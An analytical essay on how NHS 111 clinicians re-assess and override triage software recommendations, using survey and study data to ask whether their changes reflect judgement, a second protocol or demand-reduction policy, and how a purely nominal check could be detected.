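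Survey evidence mostly supports the doctors who attribute overcrowding to a lack of ward beds. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *RCEM Clinical Lead snap survey* (2026) covered the lead doctors of 81 English emergency departments on 12 January 2026. Of these doctors, 92.6% named difficulty discharging patients as a main reason for overcrowding, while 35.8% named high numbers of low-acuity patients. Their departments held 7,400 patients in 2,970 designated spaces. Patients waiting for a ward bed alone outnumbered the spaces, so the departments would still have been full if validation had kept everyone else at home. The survey took place on one Monday in winter, and the doctors who replied may have worked in the worst-hit hospitals, but the margin is large.

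NHS 111 accounts for a modest share of emergency department visits. If callers still attended at the 2013 to 2017 rates, last year's ambulance and emergency department dispositions would have led to about 190,000 visits a month. That is around 13% of the 1,439,000 attendances that an MP at the 2023 hearing gave for December 2022. Validation can prevent only some of the visits that come through NHS 111, mainly those by people who would not have stayed long. Hospitals admitted few of the adults whom NHS 111 told to make their own way to an emergency department, so redirecting such callers shortens the queue to see a doctor but frees few ward beds.

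Avoiding an ambulance journey may matter more when emergency departments are crowded. Boyle told the committee that the most serious consequence of a full department is that ambulance crews cannot hand over their patients. A crew that takes someone to a full hospital may have to wait outside, so cancelling an unnecessary journey can free the crew for much longer than the drive would have taken.

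## Do the changes show that clinicians exercise real judgement?

The changes partly show that clinicians exercise real judgement. Clinicians often depart from the software's recommendations, and their changes are somewhat related to how ill patients turn out to be, so they are not simply approving whatever it recommends. But a high reversal rate alone is not evidence of judgement, because a clinician who ignored the caller completely could have the same rate.

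In an invented example, the software sends 1,000 callers to an emergency department, and 300 of them need to go. Two validators each uphold 270 of the referrals and reverse the other 730. One picks the 270 at random, which keeps 81 of the callers who need a hospital and sends the other 219 elsewhere. The second asks good questions, keeps 243 of the callers who need a hospital and sends the other 57 elsewhere. Both have a reversal rate of 73%, the same as the GPs in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough. NHS England could not tell the two validators apart from its monthly returns, which count clinicians' decisions and contain no information about what callers needed.

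### What the nurses changed

Sexton and colleagues measured such changes in their 2023 study. It included 98,946 calls that 253 clinicians re-assessed using Odyssey, and the team later used the same calls to study accuracy. The clinicians lowered the urgency in 74% of these calls, raised it in 12% and left it unchanged in 15%.

The software rated 36,424 callers as needing care within an hour, and clinicians lowered 92% of these ratings. They lowered 6,238 (17% of the total) by five levels, to the lowest category. That category includes advice to contact a different service as well as self-care, so for some callers the change was smaller than it sounds. Clinicians also raised the rating for 63% of the callers whom the software had placed in the lowest category.

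Most of the pattern in these figures would have appeared even if the clinicians had not listened to anyone, so the figures are weaker evidence that clinicians corrected the software than they appear. The table compares the clinicians' actual ratings with those expected if they had assigned ratings at random, in the same overall proportions (2.0% emergency, 3.7% within an hour, 14.6% within two hours and so on).

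| Change to the software's rating | Actual | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered | 74% | 72% |
| Raised | 12% | 14% |
| Unchanged | 15% | 14% |
| One-hour ratings lowered | 92% | 94% |
| One-hour ratings lowered to the bottom category | 17% | 19% |
| Same-day ratings raised to two hours or less | 9% | 20% |
| Bottom-category ratings raised | 63% | 81% |

The two columns are close because the totals largely determine the result. The software rated 71% of callers as needing care within two hours and the clinicians rated only 20% that way, so most callers had to move to a less urgent rating, regardless of which ones the clinicians chose.

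The changes are evidence that the clinicians exercised judgement rather than choosing at random. They moved callers from same-day care to care within two hours about half as often as a random draw would have. They gave more urgent ratings to older patients and to people with chest pain, breathlessness or urinary symptoms, and were especially likely to lower the rating for earache and dizziness. The patients they rated as urgent also went to hospital much more often than the rest. The 74% adds very little to this evidence.

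The table also suggests that the software's rating had little influence on the clinicians. People who check a decision often stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Clinicians who did this would have kept the original rating much more often than the random draw matched it, but these clinicians kept it barely more often. However, the two programs' scales may not correspond, which could hide some agreement.

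### Could the two scales have created the downgrades?

If the researchers placed the NHS Pathways codes too high when they matched them to Odyssey's levels, clinicians did not actually lower the urgency in some of the cases recorded as downgrades.

Suppose every code was matched one level too high, so that "one hour" in NHS Pathways meant the same as "two hours" in Odyssey. The software would then have rated 37% of callers as needing care within two hours, compared with the clinicians' 20%. It would have put under 2% of callers in the lowest category, where clinicians put 19%, so at least 17% of all calls would still be downgrades. The random draw, which came close to the real figures on the original scale, gives a downgrade rate of about 50% on the shifted scale. If the codes were two levels too high, the clinicians would be more cautious than the software, but an error that large is unlikely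 because a clinician helped with the matching.

So the finding that clinicians were less cautious than the software is fairly secure, and the figure of 74% is much less so.

The study may also count a downgrade when nobody disagreed with the original decision. Some NHS Pathways codes only set a time for contacting a service, and a nurse who rings back within that time may already meet part of the need. The nurse then rates what the patient needs next, which could reasonably be less urgent.

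Neither problem arises when a clinician cancels an ambulance, because the ambulance is either sent or not. In that respect, NHS England's counts of reversals are easier to interpret than this study.

### How much depends on which clinician rings?

Sexton and colleagues found that the individual clinician was the strongest predictor of the result, ahead of the patient's age, symptoms and everything else they measured. They express the differences as odds ratios across the middle 95% of clinicians. This means setting aside the most extreme 2.5% at each end and comparing the odds of a decision for the clinician at the top of the remaining range with the odds for the clinician at the bottom. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

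The last column of the table converts these ratios into approximate percentages, assuming that clinicians are spread evenly around the median on the statistical model's scale.

| Decision | Middle half of clinicians | Odds ratio, middle 95% | Approximate range, middle 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care within six hours | 38% to 70% of calls | 55 | 14% to 90% |
| Lower the software's rating | 69% to 79% | 4.71 | 57% to 86% |
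| Raise the software's rating | 8% to 14% | 5.15 | 5% to 21% |

At the extremes, one clinician would recommend care within six hours for about one in seven callers, and another for nine in ten similar callers.

Clinicians differed a lot on urgency but much less on whether to lower the software's rating. This is because clinicians with similar downgrade rates can still give patients quite different advice. If one nurse moves a caller from one hour to four hours and another tells the same caller to stay at home, both have lowered the rating, but only the first has asked for care within six hours.

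The figure of 55 probably overstates the inconsistency. It comes from a wider set of calls, 38% of which came from somewhere other than NHS 111, and clinicians who took more of those calls may have had different patients. The model adjusts for the main symptom, age, sex, deprivation, provider and time of the call, but if a provider passes its most worrying callers to its most experienced nurses, those nurses will still look unusually cautious. The ratios for lowering and raising ratings cover only calls from NHS 111, and are also adjusted for call length and the number of calls the clinician had handled.

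In their 2025 follow-up, Sexton and colleagues also found large differences between clinicians in potential under-triage. The odds of giving a low rating to a patient whom a hospital then admitted varied about 16-fold across the middle 95% of clinicians. The odds of giving a low rating to a patient whom emergency department staff then considered very urgent varied about 8-fold. Around the average of 1.5% of calls, a 16-fold difference in odds would mean a range from roughly 0.4% for some clinicians to 6% for others.

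Much of the 16-fold variation in under-triage may result from the variation in clinicians' caution, so it does not mean that some were 16 times worse at their job. If two nurses are equally good at ranking callers by risk, but one asks for urgent care for most callers and the other for few, the second will give low ratings to more of the patients who end up in hospital. She will also spare more people an unnecessary appointment. Separating caution from skill would require each clinician's rates of both under-triage and over-triage, and the study reports only under-triage.

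Clinicians who had handled more than 2,500 calls with the software had higher odds of potential under-triage than those who had handled 1,000 to 1,800 (73% higher on the admissions measure). The overall differences by number of calls could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that clinicians become safer as they take more calls.

### New information, a second protocol or a policy?

Clinicians may change the software's decisions for at least three reasons. They may know more than the call handler and use that knowledge well. They may be following a second protocol that is less cautious than the first. Or they may be carrying out a policy of reducing demand, in which case their employer expects downgrades. Because NHS Pathways is designed to be cautious, we would expect most changes to be downgrades under all three explanations, so we can't use the direction of the changes to choose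 between them.

#### Better information and judgement

Nurses who have done this work explain convincingly what they add. O'Cathain, Sampson and colleagues (2004), in *Nurses’ views of using computerized decision support software in NHS Direct*, interviewed 24 nurses at 12 sites of the advice line that came before NHS 111. These nurses took callers through the software themselves, so they were overriding a program and not a call handler. They said the software often could not take account of a patient's history or how long a problem had lasted. One described callers with chest pain who, when she questioned them further, turned out to have just eaten a banana and been lying down.

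Doctors also change decisions when they have no second program to follow. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety of an Emergency Physician Collaboration* (Fogelson, Russi and colleagues, 2026) covers 15,196 calls to a nurse advice line in the American Midwest. The nurses used triage software and could ask an emergency physician to give a second opinion using clinical judgement. The physicians agreed with the software in 56% of cases, and chose less urgent care in 34% and more urgent care in 10%.

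The patients' later behaviour broadly fitted the physicians' advice. Within 72 hours, 32% of the downgraded patients had gone to an emergency department, compared with 73% of the upgraded ones. As in the English data, the advice itself will have caused some of this difference. Emergency departments sent home 92% of the downgraded patients who attended and 88.5% of the upgraded ones, a smaller gap than would be expected if the physicians were good at finding the seriously ill. Fogelson and colleagues did not look at deaths or missed diagnoses.

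The physicians rarely spoke to the patient and usually relied on the nurse's account, so their changes came mainly from interpreting the same information differently. An NHS 111 clinician can also ask new questions. The comparison is limited because nurses chose which calls to refer and would naturally have picked the ones where they doubted the software. Even so, it shows that downgrades can outnumber upgrades by more than three to one without a second protocol.

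The variation between clinicians is harder to explain this way. If the changes came mostly from facts about the patient, clinicians with similar callers should mostly make similar decisions.

#### A second protocol

All the clinicians in the Sexton studies used Odyssey instead of NHS Pathways. The hospital records show the pattern that a less cautious program would produce: many downgrades, more of the sickest patients missed and fewer false alarms.

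A change of threshold alone does not explain the results, though. At cut-offs that caught about the same share of the patients who went on to attend an emergency department, fewer callers were above the clinicians' cut-off than the software's (58.5% against 71%). The clinicians ranked callers differently, but better questions in Odyssey could explain that as easily as better judgement.

The variation counts against Odyssey as the main explanation, because a program that determined the result would give similar callers similar ratings whichever nurse was using it. *A mixed-methods evaluation of urgent care delivered through telephone based digital triage*, a conference abstract by Sexton, Atherton and colleagues, also reports that clinicians varied substantially in how readily they overrode both the call handler's result and Odyssey's own recommendation. Similar differences occur with other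 software and outside England. When O'Cathain, Munro and colleagues studied Scotland's NHS 24 for *The effect of attitude to risk on decisions made by nurses* (2007), researchers already knew that nurses using the same software made different decisions, and suspected that attitudes to risk were part of the reason.

Software still seems to make nurses more careful. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020) had a panel of 24 doctors assess 1,294 recorded calls to two Danish out-of-hours services. The panel found significant under-triage in 3.7% of calls taken by nurses with decision-support software and 7.3% of those taken by GPs. The nurses over-triaged more often than the GPs, but did better on four of the ten measures of how well they identified and explored the problem. This is a fairer test than hospital attendance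 because the panel judged the conversation itself. The results also give reason to doubt that clinicians judge best when they are furthest from a protocol.

#### A policy of reducing demand

Clinicians face considerable pressure to downgrade calls. NHS England promotes validation partly to avoid ambulance dispatches and emergency department visits. The providers in the Sexton studies had a more immediate reason to downgrade, because many callers who kept an urgent rating would have needed an appointment with the same provider within hours. Sexton and colleagues also think that constant public appeals to protect the NHS during the pandemic may have influenced triage.

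O'Hara, Bishop-Edwards and colleagues (2019), in *Variation in the delivery of telephone advice by emergency medical services*, observed this pressure. They watched clinicians re-assess 999 calls for 120 hours in the control rooms of three English ambulance services in 2015 and 2016, and also interviewed staff. In two of the services, clinicians thought their employer valued telephone advice mainly as a way to manage demand and meet response-time targets. In one of these two, clinicians searched for calls they could settle without an ambulance. The third service was wary of the risks, sent ambulances more readily and settled fewer calls by telephone. Its clinicians could not move a call to a lower priority, and one of them complained that downgrading was often entirely appropriate.

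An employer's policy can therefore raise or lower the reversal rate without any change in the patients or the clinicians' skill. Some NHS Direct sites banned nurses from downgrading the software's recommendation, and others discouraged them from straying too far from the site's usual pattern. A low reversal rate at one of those sites would have shown that nurses were following the policy.

But several findings are difficult to explain if clinicians were only cutting demand. They sent 2% of callers in the 2023 study, nearly 2,000 people, to emergency services that the software had not recommended. They also gave more urgent ratings on Saturdays, when out-of-hours services are usually busy and the pressure to downgrade should be greatest. (Closed GP surgeries may explain this, since a problem that could wait until tomorrow on a Tuesday might have to wait two days on a Saturday.)

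The clinicians whom O'Hara and colleagues interviewed also rejected the idea. They saw themselves as providing suitable care, and one said that "you are not there just to divert ambulances". Professionals might be expected to say so, but data on repeat contacts offer some support. Patients given telephone advice by the cautious service were more likely to contact it again within 24 hours than those advised by the two services that settled more calls. If those two had been turning away people who needed an ambulance, more of their patients should have rung back. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers only three services and they may not have recorded these figures consistently.

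Nor do NHS England's coverage targets reward a downgrade, because a conversation counts whatever the outcome.

Policy probably explains some of the differences between organisations. In the 2025 study, the odds of potential under-triage were five to seven times higher at one provider than at another, although all three providers employed a similar mix of clinicians. Policy can't explain the differences between clinicians at the same provider, which were still large after the analysis adjusted for provider. The evidence best fits a mixture of causes. Clinicians use information that the call handler lacked, and their software and employer influence how much risk they accept, but a good deal of the variation depends on the individual clinician.

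### Blame and workload

A clinician who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong has only their own reasoning to rely on, because they can't point to the software as they could if they had confirmed its decision. One of the NHS Direct nurses called the software "a safety net for the patient and a safety net for me", and others valued the justification and written record it provided. Fear of blame pushes clinicians towards agreeing with the software, so a downgrade usually means that the clinician has accepted a personal risk.

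*Paramedics' perceptions and experiences of NHS 111 in the south west of England* (Phillips, 2020) reports interviews with seven paramedics who attended patients referred by NHS 111. They blamed much of the service's caution on fear of liability, though some admitted that they were cautious themselves when something did not feel right. Six of the seven wanted more clinicians in NHS 111, and one wanted those clinicians to have more autonomy. The paramedics were critical of the service and did not validate its decisions themselves, so their accounts are better evidence of its results than of how its clinicians make decisions.

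Fear of blame can also hide a clinician's judgement. O'Cathain and colleagues found that experienced nurses had learned which guideline to open and which route to take through the questions to get the recommendation they wanted. The record then showed nurse and software in agreement, even though the nurse had decided first. The software also influenced the nurses, who absorbed its questions over time and came to regard them as their own knowledge. One said that nurses treated the software as a "bible" for their first six months.

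If NHS 111 clinicians work through NHS Pathways a second time and confirm most dispositions, they may be following the script, or they may have used their judgement in choosing the answers. The final code would be the same in both cases.

A heavy workload can reduce how much judgement clinicians exercise without this showing in the statistics. An NHS Direct nurse described taking one similar call after another over Christmas until she was "just going through the motions". In the busiest service that O'Hara and colleagues visited, a clinician complained of having no break between calls. Some of the clinician's coworkers spent whole shifts ringing patients to apologise for late ambulances, which left fewer people to do the assessments.

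There is less evidence of this kind about GPs who validate calls. Sexton and colleagues cite earlier research on out-of-hours care, which found that GPs' experience, confidence and attitude to risk affected whether they sent patients to hospital, as did the services available at the time.

### Independence and inconsistency

A check is useful only if the clinician is free to disagree with the software. That freedom lets a nurse notice what the call handler missed, but it also lets two nurses give the same patient different advice. Disagreement is useful when it is based on the patient or the care available, but it is inconsistency when it depends on who happened to pick up the case.

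Janet's case could involve either. If one paramedic cancels her ambulance because her foot is straight and another confirms it because her foot is twisted, they are responding to different injuries. If her foot is straight both times but only one paramedic thinks to ask whether a neighbour could drive her, the result depends on the paramedic. Both decisions might be defensible, and the records might look equally thorough.

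Some differences that look arbitrary have a good reason. The physicians in the American study had to consider whether a clinic would still be open within the recommended time. If it wouldn't, they could send the patient to an emergency department or accept a longer wait, so patients with the same symptoms might get different advice at 3pm and 6pm. Other differences are hard to defend. Sexton and colleagues' interviews with patients suggested that a caller's confidence and knowledge affected the urgency rating they received, which disadvantages anyone who plays down their symptoms or struggles to describe them.

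Comparing how often clinicians reverse referrals does not show whether they are using independent judgement or being inconsistent. Two validators who each reversed 73% of referrals at random would have identical rates and would agree on about 61% of callers by chance (0.73² + 0.27²). A service could learn more by having two clinicians assess the same recorded calls without seeing each other's answers. If they agreed on 90% of callers, they would clearly be responding to something in the calls. If they agreed on about 60%, the decision for each patient would be close to random. Reviewers would still need to check the decisions against what patients needed, because both clinicians could make the same mistake.

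Working more independently of colleagues may make the inconsistency worse. Brady and Harry (2023), in *What effects did home working have on 999 clinician practice*, interviewed 15 nurses and paramedics from one ambulance service who had begun assessing patients from home during the pandemic. The clinicians felt more confident, looked more things up and relied less on other people. They had also lost the chance to learn by overhearing how colleagues handled calls, which is one way clinicians in a control room pick up a common standard.

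### What would a nominal check look like?

A check is nominal if a clinician speaks to the caller but the conversation barely affects the decision. Three warning signs would be clinicians confirming nearly every decision, clinicians reversing nearly every decision, and calls too short to assess the patient.

Clinicians in the English studies often changed the original decision. Those in the 2023 study kept the software's rating in only 15% of calls, and the GPs in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough upheld 27% of referrals. On the approximate ranges above, even a clinician near the cautious end lowered more than half of the ratings. In the South East Coast project, about two-thirds of calls kept their category, but these included calls where no clinician had rung the patient.

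Near-total agreement occurs elsewhere and is not always a bad sign. *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children* (Gottwald, de Bont and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,089 consultations at Dutch out-of-hours GP centres in 2015 and 2016. Triage nurses overruled the software's urgency level in 7.8% of them. But these nurses had also asked the questions and entered the answers, so they had already influenced the result. The same 92% agreement would be more worrying in a CAS, where the clinician is supposed to take a fresh look at somebody else's assessment.

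Clinicians came closest to reversing every decision with the one-hour callers, lowering 92% of their ratings. But they rarely used the one-hour category for anyone, and they moved these callers to several different levels rather than a single one. The known rates for ambulances are much lower, with clinicians deciding that about half of the patients they assessed did not need one.

Short calls are the most plausible problem. A call handler typically needs nearly six minutes to complete the triage questions and care advice, so a clinician who finishes in two or three has probably not taken much of a history. Some short calls are adequate, for example when the patient says straight away that the pain has gone. But on one of its two measures, the 2025 study found more potential under-triage in calls under five minutes. It does not report how many calls were that short, so it can't show how common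 hurried checks are.

None of these studies covers the dispositions that NHS England now wants clinicians to check. An analyst could use the monthly returns to work out what share of these dispositions each area's clinicians confirm, and an area near 0% or 100% would deserve a closer look. The returns would not reveal an individual clinician who approved everything, because a colleague who reversed many dispositions could bring the average back to normal. To find that clinician, the provider would have to compare its own staff and listen to the recordings.
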